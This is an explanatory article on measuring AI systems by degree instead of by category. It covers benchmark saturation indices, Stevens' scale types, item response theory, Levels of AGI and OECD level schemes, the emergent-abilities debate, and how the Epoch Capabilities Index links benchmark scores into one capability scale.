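# Measuring AI capability, generality and autonomy on continuous scales

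## What does it mean to measure an AI system on a continuous scale?

Measuring an artificial intelligence (AI) system on a continuous scale means describing by degree how much it can do, how wide a range of tasks it can handle, and how little human help it needs. People more often describe AI by category. They call a system narrow or general, say that it has or has not reached human level, or place it above or below a threshold in a company's safety policy. Categories are easy to remember, but AI systems improve every few months, and a system can improve a great deal without changing category. A number on a scale can change with each improvement.

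### Capability, generality and autonomy

People who call AI "powerful" often conflate properties that need separate measures. Capability is the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, given suitable tools and prompting (the written instructions it receives). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On that account, competence means having the ability, and performance means showing it on some occasion. A language model (a system trained on large amounts of text, like those behind chatbots) may fail a sum because it has no calculator or because the question was badly worded, so one low score does not prove that it lacks the ability.

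Generality is how evenly a system's ability extends over different kinds of task, not how strong that ability is. Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction, approval or correction. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) likewise treat autonomy and generality as separate dimensions of AI agents, which are systems that act in pursuit of goals.

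Capability, generality and autonomy can differ widely within one system. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster is extremely capable at chess but cannot write a sentence. A chatbot that drafts a passable letter, gets a tax form roughly right and plays weak chess, but acts only when someone types a message, is general without being very capable or autonomous. A script that copies a company's files to a backup disk every night may run for years without supervision, but its task is very easy.

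An average score can hide how a system's abilities vary across fields. Suppose a test covers ten fields, each worth up to 100 points. An engine that scores 100 in one field and 0 in the other nine averages 10, the same as a chatbot that scores 10 in every field.

The script is a debatable example of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and they distinguish agents that execute predefined workflows from agents that act independently. The script needs no supervision, but its author fixed every step beforehand. It is autonomous if autonomy means operating without oversight, but not if it means making its own decisions. Anyone building a scale of autonomy has to choose between these meanings or measure both.

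### Benchmarks and saturation

Most measurement of AI starts with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school math word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. Another widely used benchmark, MMLU, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects.

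Truong and Koyejo (2025) argue in *AI Measurement Science* that a benchmark score is not by itself a measurement. People trust the height of the mercury in a thermometer as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat makes mercury expand. They have no such understanding of how the difference between 84% and 86% on MMLU relates to a difference in any particular ability.

Benchmarks also wear out. Saturation is the state of a test on which the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them, like a thermometer whose tube ends at 30 degrees in a heatwave. Several leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and developers of newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score at all. (Developers may also drop a test for reasons of cost or marketing.)

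Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned saturation itself into a matter of degree. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score on a benchmark and divide it by the standard error of that gap, the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. Calling the result R, they define

saturation index = exp(−R²)

which is 1 when the top five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. To stop very large tests from dominating, they count a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, the square root. On such a test, top scores running from 92% down to 90% give an R of about 0.49 and an index of 0.78, which falls in the band they label high saturation. If the fifth model had scored 82%, the index would be about 0.01.

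Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of 0.7 or more, but this count depends on how the index is calculated. When Akhtar and colleagues changed the number of models they compared or the adjustment for test size, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but each change moved more than half of them into a different band. The index also rises when the top models are all equally bad at something. The team calls this stagnation, and a new kind of model can end it. If a test is good, models clustered near its maximum score may simply have mastered the task, so saturation is not always a problem.

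### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how much information their numbers carry about the things measured. An ordinal scale gives only their order. For example, the Mohs scale ranks minerals by which can scratch which, with topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. These minerals are one step apart on the scale, but in laboratory measurements corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is nearly four times as hard as corundum.

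On an interval scale, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. But its zero is arbitrary, so an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out. A ratio scale also has a true zero. Length, weight and temperature in kelvin are all ratio scales. In kelvin, the same two objects are at about 333 and 303, so the hotter one is only about a tenth hotter.

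Stevens proposed identifying a scale's type by changing the numbers and checking whether they still represent what they are meant to. Squaring every Mohs number is harmless because the scale only ranks minerals by hardness, and their order stays the same. Squaring Celsius readings of 10, 20 and 30 gives 100, 400 and 900, which are no longer equally spaced.

A score reported to two decimal places, such as 84.37%, may still support only a ranking. Suppose system A solves half of the easy questions and none of the hard ones, B solves all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, and C solves all the easy ones and half of the hard ones. The table gives their percentage scores on two tests that differ only in the mix of easy and hard questions.

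| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy questions, 20 hard | 40 | 80 | 90 |
| 20 easy questions, 80 hard | 10 | 20 | 60 |

The systems rank in the same order on both tests. On the first, B's lead over A is four times C's lead over B, and on the second it is a quarter of C's lead over B. The systems are the same, so the relative sizes of the gaps depend on which questions the testers chose. Stevens did not want to forbid averaging ordinal scores, which had often proved useful in psychology, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal.

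### Latent variables and the item response curve

One way around the mix of questions is to estimate how difficult each question is and allow for it. Psychologists do this with latent variables, quantities that nobody observes directly but that one can infer from many observed results. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, on one scale. Applied to AI, the test-takers are models and each question is an "item". In a common version, the chance that a system answers a question correctly is

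P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where a is the slope, which sets how sharply the chance of success changes as ability passes the question's difficulty. With a = 1, a system one unit below the difficulty succeeds 27% of the time, a system exactly at it 50%, and a system one unit above it 73%. With a = 3 the same three chances are about 5%, 50% and 95%, so the question separates weaker from stronger systems much more cleanly. Multiple-choice tests need a correction, because guessing among four options already gives 25%.

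The data for fitting such a curve are a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each AI system and a column for each question. Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make the grid most probable. It has to estimate them together, since a question counts as hard if capable systems fail it and a system counts as capable if it solves hard questions. Difficulty here means difficulty for AI systems, so a question that most people find easy can be rated as hard.

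Whether a plain percentage is good enough depends on the slopes. Truong and Koyejo show that if every question has the same slope, the number of correct answers contains all the information that the grid holds about a system's ability. If slopes differ, the plain count loses some of that information. Slopes do differ in at least one area, AI safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted the model to eight benchmarks, counting safe responses as correct, and found that slopes varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark.

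*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "ability" to mean performance within a specified benchmark domain and test procedure, and warns against reading it as general intelligence. The scale for fitted abilities also has an arbitrary zero, so "twice as capable" has no meaning on it. The formula uses only the differences between abilities and difficulties, which stay the same if 5 is added to every ability and every difficulty.

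Even the equal steps on an interval scale depend on the choice of formula. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a hypothetical capability score from an item response model as its example of an interval scale. If we replaced every ability and difficulty in that model with its exponential and rewrote the formula to use their ratio, every predicted chance of success would stay the same. Abilities of 1, 2 and 3 would become about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, which are no longer equally spaced. Both versions would fit any test data equally well, so the data cannot establish that the steps are equal.

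### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when it is repeated with changes that should not matter, such as a second run or a fresh sample of similar questions. A system that gets 80 out of 100 questions right has a standard error of four percentage points, so another system's score of 83 may be higher only by chance. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

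Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A perfectly reliable test can still have low construct validity. For example, if a reasoning test accepts answers only in a complicated format, its scores will partly reflect skill at formatting, even if they are the same every time.

Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid. One tradition judges validity by accumulated evidence. Truong and Koyejo side with the Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. That requirement is hard to meet for something like "reasoning" in a language model, because there may be no single such attribute. In practice, researchers gather indirect evidence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), for example, compares how 48 benchmarks rank the same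 models, on the principle that tests of the same concept should rank them similarly.

### What a continuous measure needs

A continuous measure of an AI system requires a set of tasks, a measure of their difficulty and a rule for combining the results. The measure covers only the areas tested, so a system that nobody has tested on law has no score in law. Difficulty can be estimated from human performance, such as how long people take to complete a task, or from the failures of other AI systems. Neither method works for the hardest tasks, which no person or AI system has yet solved.

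*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) tries to avoid that problem by calculating difficulty from the task itself. Models must continue sequences, and the difficulty of each sequence is an estimate of the search effort needed to find its rule. The unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the effort. Hernández-Orallo presents this as a ratio scale, with a true zero. Across twelve models, success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. However, the scale partly depends on present-day AI, because the probabilities used to calculate the bits come from a particular language model.

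The rule for combining results can by itself change which system scores higher. On the ten-field test described earlier, the chess engine and the chatbot tie at 10 if their scores are averaged across fields. The engine leads 100 to 10 if only each system's best field counts, and the chatbot leads 10 to 0 if only the worst counts.

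## Why not simply sort AI systems into narrow and general?

People usually sort AI systems into two groups. Narrow AI does one job or a few related ones, such as playing chess or checking spelling. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine that can do the whole range of mental work that people can. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, in a little-noticed article on military technology. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested it again a few years afterwards as a book title, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) (roughly, "GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?").

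In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term "AGI" as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Some researchers thought their colleagues had given up on broadly capable machines to work on single games. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative because it implied everyone else was wasting their time. Some of the supposedly narrow work, including work on games, later helped the whole field.

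Two groups are useful only if people can agree which one a system belongs to. With today's strongest systems they cannot.

### One system, many verdicts

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Within days, some people had declared that it was AGI, others that it was not, and others that AGI had arrived years earlier. They disagreed largely because they defined AGI differently.

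OpenAI's charter reserves the term AGI for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". By this definition, a system has to beat people, not just match them, and do so with little supervision. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reviewed the public evidence the day after the launch. The evidence showed a major advance in computer use and rapid learning, among other things, but did not show superiority to humans at most economically valuable work, and Bauschard settled on the label "proto-AGI".

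ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, instead defines AGI in terms of learning, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the test software also preserved its internal reasoning between steps. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the higher figure and describes the benchmark as saturated.

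ARC Prize says its test series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. A score of 99.9% could mean that the gap has closed, or that this test can no longer detect it. Marcus (2026) took the second view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, considering the result impressive but not proof of AGI and expecting many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Others would have settled the question without looking at Astra's scores. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviews Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. Joscha Bach, another researcher in the article, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first.

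Legg now prefers a scale to a single threshold for AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the entire range of human thought, including feats like devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and superintelligence lies beyond that. Legg put the odds of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years later. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and expects it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

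OpenAI's leaders have stopped treating the charter definition as a test that a model passes or fails. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", and that people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold* reports that by January 2025 he was calling it "a very sloppy term" and pointing to OpenAI's five levels of progress. He added that each of the five levels would count as AGI to some people. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define the term.

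At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

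Continued disagreement over whether Astra is AGI is not evidence that it isn't, although Huxiu argues that the debate would have stopped if Astra had really reached AGI. People can keep disagreeing for as long as they mean different things by "AGI". Bach's objection, for example, is partly about how much a system has to read, so it would still apply to a far more capable successor that had read just as much.

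### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed several dividing lines between AI systems instead of one. They examined nine earlier definitions of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them.

The first is to define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it, so AGI does not require consciousness or humanlike thinking. The second is to consider performance as well as generality. The team therefore rejected the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. A model that will attempt any mathematics problem but is not reliably correct is general, but it does not perform well enough. The third is that the tasks should be cognitive, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical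 ability adds to a system's generality, but AGI does not require it.

The fourth principle is to judge a system by what it could do, whether or not it has been deployed. A system that could do a job qualifies even if the law or public opinion keeps it out of the workplace. Morris and colleagues see the charter definition as weak on this point, since economic value seems to appear only once someone puts the system to work. The fifth principle is that test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if that makes them harder to score. The last is to describe the stages on the way to AGI, not just the endpoint, much as the car industry has standard levels of driving automation.

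The result is a grid with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. The examples below are the team's own, from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | calculator software | people doing small online tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
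| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. To be competent at writing English, for example, a system has to write at least as well as half of the adults who are literate and fluent in it. A general system has to reach a level's percentile on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple code but only emerging in most other tasks, including mathematics, so the team placed it at level 1 overall.

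Autonomy has a separate six-level scale, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. Higher capability makes more autonomy possible, but a designer can still choose to give a system less.

Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks make up the grid's test of generality, or how many of them a system must pass. They mention a 90% pass mark as the kind of rule they hesitate to set. The pass mark can change a system's rating. Suppose a system performs as well as the median skilled adult on 87 of 100 tasks. It is a Competent AGI if the pass mark is 85%, but an Emerging AGI, the same as ChatGPT in 2023, if the pass mark is 90%. The team considers Competent AGI the best match for many older definitions of AGI.

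The other gap is in the columns, which keep the old division into narrow and general. Performance has six levels, but generality has only these two. A system that handles five kinds of task and one that handles fifty must either share a column or be separated by a boundary that nobody has defined.

### The OECD's five-level scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, rates AI separately in nine domains instead of using a single column for generality. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in beta, cover domains including language, creativity, problem solving, vision, object handling and robotics.

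Each domain has five levels, and experts described what AI can do at each one without using percentiles. In problem solving, a level 1 system handles structured problems stated in precise technical terms. A level 3 system can turn a problem in everyday language, like a word problem in a school exam, into a formal one. A level 5 system would notice and solve messy real-life problems, such as bullying, that involve other people and several fields.

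The published ratings describe models of the GPT-4o generation, so they are out of date as a guide to current AI, but they still show how the scales work. The OECD put the best language models at roughly level 3 in language. It put both ChatGPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 in social interaction, for nearly opposite reasons. ChatGPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body and no sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems.

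This happens because each scale combines several qualities. The language scale has six, including the number of languages a system knows, how well it reasons and whether it keeps learning, and a system can be advanced in some and not in others. The OECD lists dialogue as a typical task for level 4 in language, yet it rates the model behind ChatGPT, which is best known for dialogue, at level 3. In problem solving, the OECD did not give language models a single level. They could accept problems in everyday words, which is level 3, but the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to level 1.

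The creativity ratings are even less reliable. The OECD's experts write that current AI can produce surprising work, which would put it at level 3, but a few lines later they write that most generative systems struggle to surprise. When levels are described in words, ratings depend a lot on the rater's judgement.

### What a level hides

Any set of levels puts some systems of very different ability in the same level and some of nearly equal ability in different levels. Morris and colleagues' percentiles give a rough example. If skill at a task follows a bell curve among the adults who have it, systems at the 51st and 89th percentiles are about 1.2 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation is the usual unit of spread), yet both are Competent. A system at the 90th percentile is Expert, although it is only about 0.06 standard deviations above the one at the 89th, less than a twentieth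 of the first gap.

The problem is worse at the top level, level 5 (Superhuman), because it has no upper limit. A chess engine slightly better than the world champion and a second engine that would beat the first every time are both rated Superhuman.

Levels also distort how progress looks over time. A developer could improve a model from the 51st to the 89th percentile over two years with no change of level, then gain one more point in a week and announce that the model had reached the Expert level. Someone who saw only the levels would think the model had made no progress for two years and then suddenly improved a great deal.

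### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Sudden jumps can appear even when AI systems aren't sorted into levels, and in the early 2020s researchers argued over whether AI progress contained many such jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If that was right, the next model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

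*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. For example, an answer to a ten-step problem might count only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
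|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

On ten-step problems where every step must be right, raising a model's accuracy per step from 0.50 to 0.70 adds only about three percentage points to its final score, while the smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 49. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 100 such problems, a model at 0.60 has about a 55% chance of getting none right, and so appearing to have no ability. Testing only that model and one at 0.95 makes steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

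The three researchers found this pattern in real models. When they took arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and gave partial credit for nearly correct strings of digits, the sharp jumps turned into smooth improvement. Larger test sets showed that the weaker models had been doing better than chance all along. And in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities showed up under just two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a near miss. (The p¹⁰ formula is a simplification, of course. A model that checks its work can recover from a bad step, and one that has misunderstood the question may get every step wrong together.)

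Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, replied in a blog post that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and not much use. This seems right for some uses. If a bridge design is safe only when all ten calculations are correct, the engineer needs the all-or-nothing score, and that score does rise sharply. But a forecaster who wants to know when it will rise should watch the score for single steps, which starts rising much earlier.

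Another reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On several benchmarks, including MMLU and the grade-school mathematics of GSM8K, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then began to rise. The pattern remained when the team used continuous scores. So the scoring rule does not produce all abrupt changes, and Schaeffer and colleagues had never claimed that it did. A continuous scale can record a real jump as two readings far apart, but it should not introduce jumps of its own.

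### The case for keeping categories

The big advantage of categories is that people can use them. A minister or a head teacher is unlikely to read a table of ability estimates but can remember "competent" or "level 3". Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for policymakers as much as for researchers, and they attached typical risks to each level, such as mass job displacement around Expert AGI. A category can be useful while people still disagree about its definition. Bauschard points out that AI could make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete before it meets every philosopher's definition of AGI. Such disagreement causes more trouble in law. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI is "simply impossible".

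The line between narrow and general may also mark a real difference in kind. Language models learn one task, predicting the next word, and in that sense are as specialised as a chess engine. But Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting words well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters this task can attempt an open-ended set of others. He says language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in language models. They are more separate in people, since some patients with brain damage lose the ability to understand speech but can still play chess or do mathematics.

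I find it plausible that something important changed between chess engines and chatbots, and a scale that showed only gradual progress from one to the other would hide it. But if Agüera y Arcas is right, AI became general years ago, and ChatGPT as it was in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra both count as general.

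## How are scores from different tests joined into one capability scale?

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Developers then have little reason to run them on new models, and older models would score close to zero on the harder benchmarks that replace them, so models released a few years apart often have no benchmark scores in common.

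Three mathematics tests show the gaps. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME is a practice paper for an American high-school competition, and FrontierMath is a collection of much harder problems. The table gives percentage scores from Epoch AI's data. The last two models could reason at length before answering.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
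| Llama 2-7B (2023) | 17 | – | – |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 92 | 1 | – |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 91 | 7 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | – | 58 | 3 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | – | 91 | 27 |

No model in the data has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. Comparing Llama 2-7B with GPT-5 is still possible through the models in between, but it requires a rule for converting percentage scores into distances.

### From percentages to distances

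Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, take that rule from item response theory. They apply its S-shaped curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a slope and a difficulty (again for AI models, not for people).

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 130 is 10 points below the difficulty, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 27%. A model at 150 should score 73%. The same capability gain raises the score less when a model is already well above the difficulty. Going from 130 to 140 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 170 to 180 adds only three.

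The slope depends on how varied a benchmark's tasks are. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with capabilities close to 145, but it is useful over a narrower range.

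### Linking two models through a third

Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.1. Model A took only the old test, model B took both, and model C took only the new one.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | – |
| B | 73% | 50% |
| C | – | 88% |

B's lead over A on the old test corresponds to 20 points of capability, and C's lead over B on the new test corresponds to another 20. So C is 40 points above A, although A and C never took the same test. The formula also predicts that A would score about 12% on the new test and C about 95% on the old one.

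This comparison depends on B, the only model that took both tests. If B's developers had trained it on problems very like those in the new test, B's score there would be too high, and C would seem closer to A than it really is. The comparison also depends on the slope. With a slope of 0.2 on the new test, the same scores would put C only 10 points above B. Finding the right slope requires a second shared model. If the old test puts a model D 10 points above B, the gap between their scores on the new test shows how much a 10-point difference in capability changes scores there.

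In real data, the links between tests can be weak. Only five models in Epoch AI's data for the three mathematics tests have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. They scored 82% to 92% on GSM8K and 1% to 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, close to the flat ends of both curves. On a test with a slope of 0.1, the difference between 1% and 7% corresponds to 20 points of capability, so a few lucky answers could change the estimate a lot, but dozens of other benchmarks help to connect the same models.

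### Fitting the whole table at once

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, rather than building these chains one by one. About four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs have no score. To ensure enough overlap, they left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

The program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It predicts each known score, then adjusts all the numbers together to minimize the squared errors, with a small penalty for extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The program isn't given a model's release date or the amount of computing power used to train it, yet the estimated capabilities of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time.

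As with any item response scale, the zero point is arbitrary. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach and adds new results as they arrive. Epoch AI gave it a more convenient scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the paper and supplied two of its five authors, but Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

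An ECI point has no meaning outside the index. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing score differences with familiar jumps between models. For example, o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. But people's impressions of those jumps may not match the scale. Many were less impressed by GPT-5 than they had been by GPT-4, yet the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.0 units and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 only about 0.6. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many notable models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later step feel smaller, and that the estimate for GPT-3 may be off because it rests on little data.

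### Missing scores and unequal tests

Developers choose which results to publish and may leave out the bad ones, so the empty cells in the table are not random and can bias the scores more than random gaps would. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

Which scores are missing can affect even the order of the best models. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. A mathematics index of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these figures:

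| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Astra leads overall, but if Epoch AI had only software results for these two models, Fable 5.1 would come out ahead.

Differences in testing conditions also make scores harder to compare. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 36% on OTIS Mock AIME without extended reasoning and 78% with it. The two settings have separate entries in the index, at about 138 and 142.5. Outside testers often use different prompts and tools, and the index cannot fully correct for this. When Ho and colleagues had results for one model under several settings, they used the highest, which favours models tested many times.

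The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the subjects they cover. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. They use each benchmark's average score because results for individual questions are often unavailable, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make its subject count roughly twice as much, even with no new questions.

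### The authors' own checks

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depended on these choices. They repeated the fit 100 times, each time dropping some of the benchmarks at random. The best models gained 0.55 units a year with the full set of benchmarks. The median across the repeats was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The results changed very little when they used a different benchmark to set the zero and the unit, or when they changed the minimum number of tests per model, although a lower minimum produced more models with implausible values.

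It mattered more when they added the sparse data from before 2023, which lowered the yearly gain to 0.42 units.

These results are more reassuring about individual benchmarks than about the collection as a whole. If you remove tests at random from a collection heavy on mathematics, the rest will usually be heavy on mathematics too. The checks therefore cannot show how models would rank on a very different collection, such as one made up mostly of office work.

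Another check replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the curve 86.4%, so the data give little reason to prefer either. Both were typically off by about 10 percentage points, which is accurate enough to tell GPT-4 from GPT-5 but not to predict exactly how a model will do on a particular test.

Some of the errors are similar across models from the same developer. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Several Gemini models do the opposite. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that the two developers have different priorities. It is also a reason to question whether one number can describe a model.

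Finally, they looked for signs that developers tune models to particular tests. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever published a score on it, and compared nine such benchmarks with ten others. Models rated 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that tuning is harmless, because the groups were small and a developer can publish a score without having trained for the test. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far these models are behind the best closed ones.

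### The Bayesian version

In autumn 2026 Epoch AI rebuilt the index as a Bayesian model. The older method looked for the single set of numbers that best fitted the scores. A Bayesian method starts with a range of possible values for each unknown and uses the data to work out how plausible each value is. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says Epoch made the change to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly.

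The S-shaped curve stays the same. Epoch AI starts by treating all capabilities and difficulties within a wide range as equally plausible. It assumes that slopes vary around a common centre and estimates from the data how widely they vary, so results from other benchmarks help estimate the slope of a benchmark with few scores. The method still doesn't use release dates or training costs.

Each benchmark also has its own level of noise, which shrinks as the expected score p approaches 0 or 1:

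standard deviation = 2 × noise × √(p(1 − p))

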